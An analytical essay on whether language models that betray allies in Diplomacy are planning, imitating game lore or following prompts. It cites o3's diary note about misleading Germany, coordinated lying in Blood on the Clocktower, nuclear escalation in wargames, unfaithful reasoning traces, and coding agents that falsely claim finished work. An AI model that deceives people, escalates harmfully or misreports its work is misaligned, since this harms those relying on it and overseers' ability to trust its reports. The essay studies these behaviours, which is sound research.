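A model that attacks an ally may have calculated that the attack will improve its position, or it may be imitating players in Diplomacy stories. The orders can be identical in both cases. Duffy and colleagues favour the first explanation, writing that "sophisticated betrayal timing" and long-term planning emerged without training and that this shows reasoning beyond pattern matching. But they give no figures on when betrayals happened, so their evidence for the claim is mainly a few striking games.

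### Three explanations

If betrayal is planned, the model breaks its promise because it expects to gain by doing so. The expected gain from attacking an ally is roughly

Gain = p × g − r

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, g is the value of what it captures, and r is the loss from the victim's revenge and everyone else's distrust. Suppose Italy has a 70 per cent chance of taking Trieste, worth one centre, and expects to lose 0.3 centres later for breaking its promise. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.4 centres. If Austria brings an army back and the chance falls to 10 per cent, Italy would lose 0.2 centres on average and should keep its word. A planner doesn't have to do this calculation, but its choices have to change when the expected gain does.

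Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and in writing about Diplomacy, a long and friendly alliance often ends in a "stab", the hobby's word for a betrayal. A model that imitated this writing would break its promise and attack an ally when the text so far resembled such stories, even if the attack gained nothing.

The model may also just be following instructions. Duffy and colleagues told every model in their benchmark to expand aggressively and control 18 centres, and the nearest centres usually belong to neighbours. A model following those instructions would attack its neighbours even if it had never read about Diplomacy.

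| | Planning | Imitation | Obeying the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the ally is exposed and can't easily hit back | At dramatic points, such as after a long alliance | Whenever there is something to capture |
| Preparation | Units move into place and messages draw defenders away | The messages sound right, but the units may be in the wrong place | Units advance on allies and enemies alike |
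| The gain gets larger or smaller | Betrayals rise and fall with it | Little change | Little change |
| Powers and game get neutral names | Little change | Fewer betrayals | Little change |
| New rules reward peace | Fewer betrayals | Little change | Little change if the prompt still calls for conquest |
| The prompt no longer calls for conquest | Little change if the scoring stays the same | Little change | Fewer betrayals |

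Prompting, imitation and planning can combine in a single betrayal. The model may get its aim from the prompt, learn from stories to reassure a neighbour before attacking, and plan which neighbour to attack and when. Many human players learn the game in a similar way, by reading about betrayals and then trying one when it looks advantageous.

The timing of a betrayal is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because written accounts of the game partly reflect its payoffs. Human players tend to betray allies who have left a border open, so a model that imitates those accounts well would learn to do the same. A well-timed betrayal is strong evidence of planning only if the position or the payoffs differ from those in the accounts.

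### What o3 wrote, and what it did

The best-known evidence of planning is a note in o3's private diary from the 2025 tournament. According to Firstpost, which cites Duffy, o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was prepared to "exploit German collapse". Firstpost quotes only those three words of the entry and doesn't give the turn or the orders that followed.

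If that account is accurate, o3 wrote down the deception and its purpose before the opportunity came, which makes an honest mistake or a badly written order very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because a story about a schemer would contain the same kind of note.

The orders themselves are available for another game, which o3 won as Germany in May 2025. In that game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing Italy, failed to support o3's attack on Warsaw. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), a machine-written report on the game, lists the players' promises next to their orders.

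In Spring 1912, o3 told Italy and Russia that its army in Galicia would withdraw to Silesia. It asked Italy to hold its units in Rumania and Serbia and to send nothing into Galicia, Bohemia or Budapest, as proof of good faith. Then it ordered the army into Budapest, a supply centre. Rumania and Serbia both border Budapest, so o3 had asked Italy not to move the units best placed to stop it.

In Fall 1914, o3 promised to support a Russian army moving from Warsaw to Ukraine and to hold its own army in Silesia. Instead, it attacked Warsaw from Silesia with support from Prussia. If Russia trusted the promise, its army would be trying to leave Warsaw, and if the army stayed without support, o3 would still win by two to one. The attack also came in the Fall, when captures count immediately.

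Both attacks fit the planning column well. In each case, the false promise encouraged the victim to do something that made the attack easier, which a vague assurance of friendship would not have done. The move to Budapest was less well timed, because Italy and Russia had another turn to respond before the capture counted. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* also contains none of o3's private notes from these turns, so o3 may have meant its promises and changed its mind when writing the orders. That is hard to believe of both promises, given how precisely each suited the attack.

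These are also two of the ten highest-scoring moments out of 228, and the scoring favours drama. Another of the ten is Italy's "betrayal" of Austria in Winter 1907, a build turn in which nobody can attack. With no promise to cite, the model that wrote the entry inferred an alliance from the phrase "erstwhile Habsburg ally" and gave the moment 10 out of 10. So stories about Diplomacy may influence the models that label betrayals as well as those that play.

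A planner should also treat different opponents and situations differently. Kimi-K2 bullied a weak neighbour in one game and gave way to a strong one in another, but this is poor evidence because so much else differed between the games. The nuclear crises in Payne's 2026 study are better evidence. Payne reports in his newsletter article *Shall we play a game?* that GPT-5.2 usually matched its actions to its words and avoided escalation when a crisis had no deadline. Under a deadline, it launched sudden nuclear attacks its opponents hadn't expected.

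Before one escalation in those crises, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its rivals "likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses", and that attacking would exploit their mistake. This closely matches the planning explanation. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour makes strategic sense too, because a deadline leaves less time for lost trust to do harm. But thrillers also reach their climax at deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been imitating fiction, and Payne's crises don't separate the two explanations.

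### Threats, costumes and pointless breaches

Much of what the models write is imitation. R1 threatened to burn a fleet in the Black Sea, and Every (2025) reports that its personality changed depending on which country it played. o3 signed a message as Tsar Nicholas, and Kimi-K2 answered as the Sultan. The printed prompts name each model's country but don't mention monarchs, so the models added those themselves.

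However, the persona a model adopts in its messages reveals little about how it chooses its orders. o3 conquered Turkey efficiently while writing as the Tsar. A model can draw its writing style from stories and still choose its targets based on the position on the board.

Promises broken for no benefit are better evidence against planning. In the May 2025 game, Qwen3's Austria agreed in Spring 1901 that its fleet in Trieste would stay on the defensive as long as the Italian army in Venice held. The army held, but the fleet sailed to Albania, which has no supply centre. A year later, Italy took Trieste with a single army, which it couldn't have done if a unit had been holding there.

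*Diplomacy Game Analysis* labels Austria's move a stab, but moving the fleet to Albania is also part of the Balkan Gambit, one of the best-known Austrian openings. Qwen3 may have imitated a standard opening rather than a betrayal, and its promise may have had no effect on the move.

Mistral-Small failed to give three-quarters of the support it offered other players, and most of its units held. It seems to have learned more about how Diplomacy players talk than about how they attack. This doesn't show that it copied betrayals, though, because badly written orders would produce the same results.

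Differences between models also count against the idea that game lore alone makes them treacherous. Diplomacy is famous for backstabbing, and developers train most large models on broadly similar web text, so if that lore were enough, GPT-4 and Claude should have betrayed their allies too. But GPT-4 hardly fought at all in the 2023 games, and Every describes Claude models that chose peace even when it meant certain defeat.

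### Is the model only playing a part?

The peaceful models may have been imitating something other than writing about the game. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that a chat model is best understood as playing a character. Its developers train it to play a helpful assistant, and a prompt can give it another role. On this account, a model in a Diplomacy game may be playing a ruthless statesman, a helpful assistant in command of Austria, or a mixture of both. Claude's preference for peace could come from the assistant character.

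Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a model doesn't settle on one character at the start. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object before answering any questions, but a model may answer them all without having picked one, and name an object only at the end. Rerunning the last step may produce a different object that fits the same answers.

Similarly, when a model playing Italy promises to leave Trieste alone, it may not yet be settled whether it will attack. Critical state analysis, which replays one phase many times, could test this. If Italy attacked in nearly all of 100 replays that began just after the promise, the position and messages would already have made the betrayal almost certain. If it attacked in half of them, neither breaking the promise nor keeping it would have been settled when Italy made it.

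The role-play account makes it possible to describe a lying character without claiming that the model itself wants to deceive anyone. Shanahan and colleagues don't conclude that role-played deception is harmless. A system that acts on a part it is playing can do as much damage as one that intends to deceive. Park and colleagues took a similar view of Cicero.

Other philosophers are more willing to attribute mental states to the model itself. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that language models meet several standard conditions for having internal representations. They find the evidence less conclusive on whether models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires.

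Another objection is that a model can role-play and plan at the same time. An actor playing a chess champion in a film can move the pieces as the script directs, but to win a real game in that role, the actor has to find good moves. Likewise, a model can sound like a schemer by copying schemers' phrases, but to scheme successfully against six opponents in an unfamiliar position, it has to work out which lie will get an opponent to move which army. This takes planning whether we attribute it to the model or to the character it plays, though that distinction may matter for philosophy.

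### Can a model play Diplomacy from memory?

Duffy and colleagues write that Diplomacy is too open-ended for a model to solve by recognising patterns or recalling its training data. If true, this would be strong evidence against imitation. They are right that a model can't rely on memorised games, but they go too far in ruling out pattern recognition.

A player can't get through a whole game by recalling an old one. There are too many possible orders, seven players change the position every turn, and nobody's messages repeat exactly. Memory can help only near the beginning, because every game starts from the same position and hobbyists have named and analysed the openings.

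A player can do well at Diplomacy by recognising what usually works, without searching ahead. DipNet and DipLLM both beat earlier programs this way, though they had far more direct training on Diplomacy positions than a chat model gets.

A model could imitate betrayal without memorising moves, by learning a script such as reassuring a neighbour, waiting until its border is open and then attacking. The script contains no provinces or units, so it would apply to positions nobody has written about. The models have clearly learned conventions of this kind. To keep Italy and Russia out of Budapest, o3 proposed a chain of five demilitarised provinces, and such zones are a standard bargaining device among Diplomacy players.

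Some test designers avoid the problem by picking a game that models are unlikely to know. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a relatively obscure card-based adventure game partly for this reason. By contrast, people have written about Diplomacy for decades.

Researchers could remove much of the familiar material by giving the powers neutral names, redrawing the map or disguising the rules. Duffy and colleagues report no such test, and none of the other Diplomacy studies described earlier is known to have had chat models negotiate on an altered map or under invented names. Welfare Diplomacy changed the payoffs, and GPT-4 was more peaceful as a result, but the players could read the new goal in the prompt, so the change in behavior is as consistent with following instructions as with planning.

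The closest test of disguised rules uses much simpler games. In *Strategic behavior of large language models* (2024), Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari gave models the same two-player games in different social settings, including international diplomacy and a meeting between friends. A player who cared only about the payoffs would ignore the setting. GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting and reasoned poorly about the payoffs, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded to both. The story around a game can therefore change what a model does even when the payoffs stay the same, although these models are much older than o3.

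### Did the researchers ask for it?

Duffy wrote in Every that R1 had decided on aggression "unprompted" when it sent a message threatening the Black Sea fleet. Nobody had asked for that message, but if the tournament prompts resembled the ones the team later published, they had already given R1 the goal of world domination.

The published prompts could also produce broken promises without any plan. During negotiation, the model is asked for messages that advance its interests, and it may promise peace because peace seems useful. Afterwards, it receives the order prompt, which opens with the demand for 18 centres. A model that reacts to the latest instruction could make a sincere promise and break it minutes later. Duffy and colleagues didn't compare promise-keeping under different prompts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

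A recent wargame suggests that instructions could have a large effect on whether models escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI models. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and both sides used nuclear weapons.

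Payne, by comparison, found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulations. Some analysts attribute such results to models imitating training text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson suggest that the players' objectives may matter more. They add that they ran each version too few times to tell which matters more, and that their players wrote moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu.

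The result is still hard to explain by simple imitation. The models had presumably read the same books about nuclear strategy in all three versions, and a border dispute between two rival nuclear powers is a strong cue for escalation. If that cue were enough, the first two crises should have escalated as well.

### How far can private notes be trusted?

The most direct way to look for a plan is to read what the model wrote before it acted. In *When Agents Lie*, five models play ten rounds of a simple game. In each round, every model privately writes down what it intends to do and what it will announce, then makes its announcement, then acts. If its action differs from its announcement, the researchers can check whether the private plan already contained the lie.

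In the games where models lied most, they had planned more than 90 per cent of their broken announcements. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. A model can evidently break its word with or without planning to, depending on the game.

The rates also varied with the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9 per cent in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. A fixed habit of betrayal can't explain these differences, although the models may also be imitating different stories in different games.

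Models didn't always benefit from the lies they planned. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' cost. Each player gets 2 points if everyone orders an expensive meal and 3 if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements in this game and scored 2 points. Llama broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one. Its five copies averaged 2.99 points, almost the best possible shared result. The false announcements gave them no obvious advantage over honest ones, and Llama didn't appear to have planned for one.

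In the same game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, after it had seen the results. This fits a player that responds to payoffs, but *When Agents Lie* also allows that the model may be following a rule of thumb triggered by the wording of the prompt.

The paper warns that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action, and other evidence supports this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt. When a model used the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models also played in the Diplomacy tournament.

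Models' later accounts of their own work aren't reliable either. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In about two thirds of runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in roughly four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. These were final reports rather than private reasoning, but a diary that summarises a negotiation is also a kind of report.

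An omission from a Diplomacy diary therefore proves very little. Kimi-K2's entry before its invasion of Italy listed the military advantages and didn't mention the agreement it was about to break. The model may have forgotten the agreement, ignored it, or taken it into account without writing it down. An explicit note such as o3's is more informative, because a model has less reason to invent a deception than to leave one out. But the harness prompts the model to state whether it intends to keep its agreements, and it labels the diary "Your inner thoughts and plans", so a model playing a schemer could write the same kind of note.

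The harness shows the model its diary again on later turns, so once o3 had written that it was ready to exploit Germany's collapse, that sentence could influence its next orders. Even if the entry began as an imitation of a scheming diplomat, it could then work as a plan.

### Shared lies in Blood on the Clocktower

The 2025 games leave some doubt about whether chat models can plan a deception at all, but newer models clearly can. Patel's Clocktower Bench (November 2026) uses Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to keep the other players from executing its leader, the Demon. Patel ran 386 games with one model playing the whole good team and another the whole evil team.

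In one game, GPT-6 Astra ran the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon pretended to have a role that identifies suspects. One of its teammates suggested that the Demon accuse him, since his power would still help the team after his death. The good players executed him, and one of them later used a real power to confirm that he had been evil. The good players therefore trusted the Demon until it had killed enough of them to win.

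In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team. The good players had correctly singled out the Demon, but one of his teammates would become the new Demon if he died. That teammate realized this and joined the calls to execute him. She also proposed that, if the game continued after his death, the players should next execute someone who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint would make the good team lose. The Saint agreed to the deal, and the Demon used his last words to support the plan.

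Sacrificing a teammate to gain trust is a familiar trick in these games, and the models may have learned it from people. The trap for the Saint is harder to explain by imitation alone, because it depended on a particular combination of roles, on what the other players would conclude when the game continued, and on a teammate who understood the plan without discussing it publicly. The evil player also described the opportunity in her private reasoning before she acted on it.

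Patel found rapid progress over 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 430 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. That corresponds to Astra winning about 92 per cent of their games. But Patel writes that the games also show limits in how well the models plan and reason over long periods.

This makes planned betrayal by a strong model in Diplomacy more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a model would choose to betray, because Clocktower requires the evil team to lie. The models in Patel's games are also much newer than those in the 2025 tournament, so their skill is weak evidence of whether o3 planned its lies a year earlier.

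### An experiment to separate the explanations

Critical state analysis already provides most of what a proper test needs. Researchers could start from a saved position in which a model playing Italy has promised not to attack Trieste. Italy has armies in Venice and Tyrolia, and Austria's army in Vienna is committed elsewhere. They would keep the board and the messages fixed and change three other things.

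The first change is to the gain. The prompt would state that the game ends after this turn, that each player's score is the total value of its centres, and that Trieste is worth zero, one or three points, depending on the version. The attack would be equally easy in every version, and Austria would have no chance to retaliate. In the formula above, only g varies, while p stays the same and r is close to zero.

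The researchers would also run each version with the normal names and with neutral ones. In the neutral version, Italy might become "Player 4" and Trieste "Area 17", and the word "Diplomacy" wouldn't appear. A model might still recognise the game from its rules, so the researchers should ask it afterwards what game it was playing. They would also compare the existing conquest prompt with one that plainly states the scoring.

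Three values, two sets of names and two prompts make 12 versions. Running 120 replays of each would give 1,440 results for one position. The margin of error would be about 13 percentage points for a difference between two versions, and about 5 for a comparison of all the replays with normal names against all those with neutral names. At the price Duffy and colleagues give for their replays, the full set would cost less than $120 with a small model, though much more with one like o3.

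If the model playing Italy plans its betrayals, it should attack more often as Trieste becomes more valuable, whichever names and prompt are used. If it copies stories, it should betray less often under neutral names, and the value of Trieste should matter little. If it is following instructions, most of the change should come from removing the call for conquest. If the value of Trieste mattered only under the normal names, the model would have learned when Diplomacy players betray one another but would be unable to apply this elsewhere.

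The test also needs versions in which Italy has made no promise. Without them, the researchers couldn't separate what makes a model betray from what makes it attack. If a model attacked Trieste equally often with and without a promise, the promise would have no effect on whether it attacked. A model that copied the typical story of a stab might attack more often after a long alliance than after no contact.

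Human stories about the game already show players gaining from attacks on exposed centres, so some test positions should offer a gain that appears in no story. The researchers could make Tyrolia, which has no supply centre in the normal game, worth three points and Trieste worth nothing. Suppose Italy had armies in Venice and Piedmont and had promised Austria to stay out of Tyrolia. If a model playing Italy kept that promise under the normal scoring but broke it under the new scoring, it could hardly be following a story about Tyrolia and would have to be using the rules it was given.

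These tests should use promises of peace, because a model can break a promise of support just by writing an invalid order. Researchers would need perhaps 20 different positions to show that a result wasn't peculiar to Trieste. They could use the same replays to test whether the diary contributes to betrayal. They would delete any line in which the model recorded that it was misleading its ally, leave the rest unchanged, and count the attacks again. Clearly fewer attacks would mean that the note had helped cause the betrayal.
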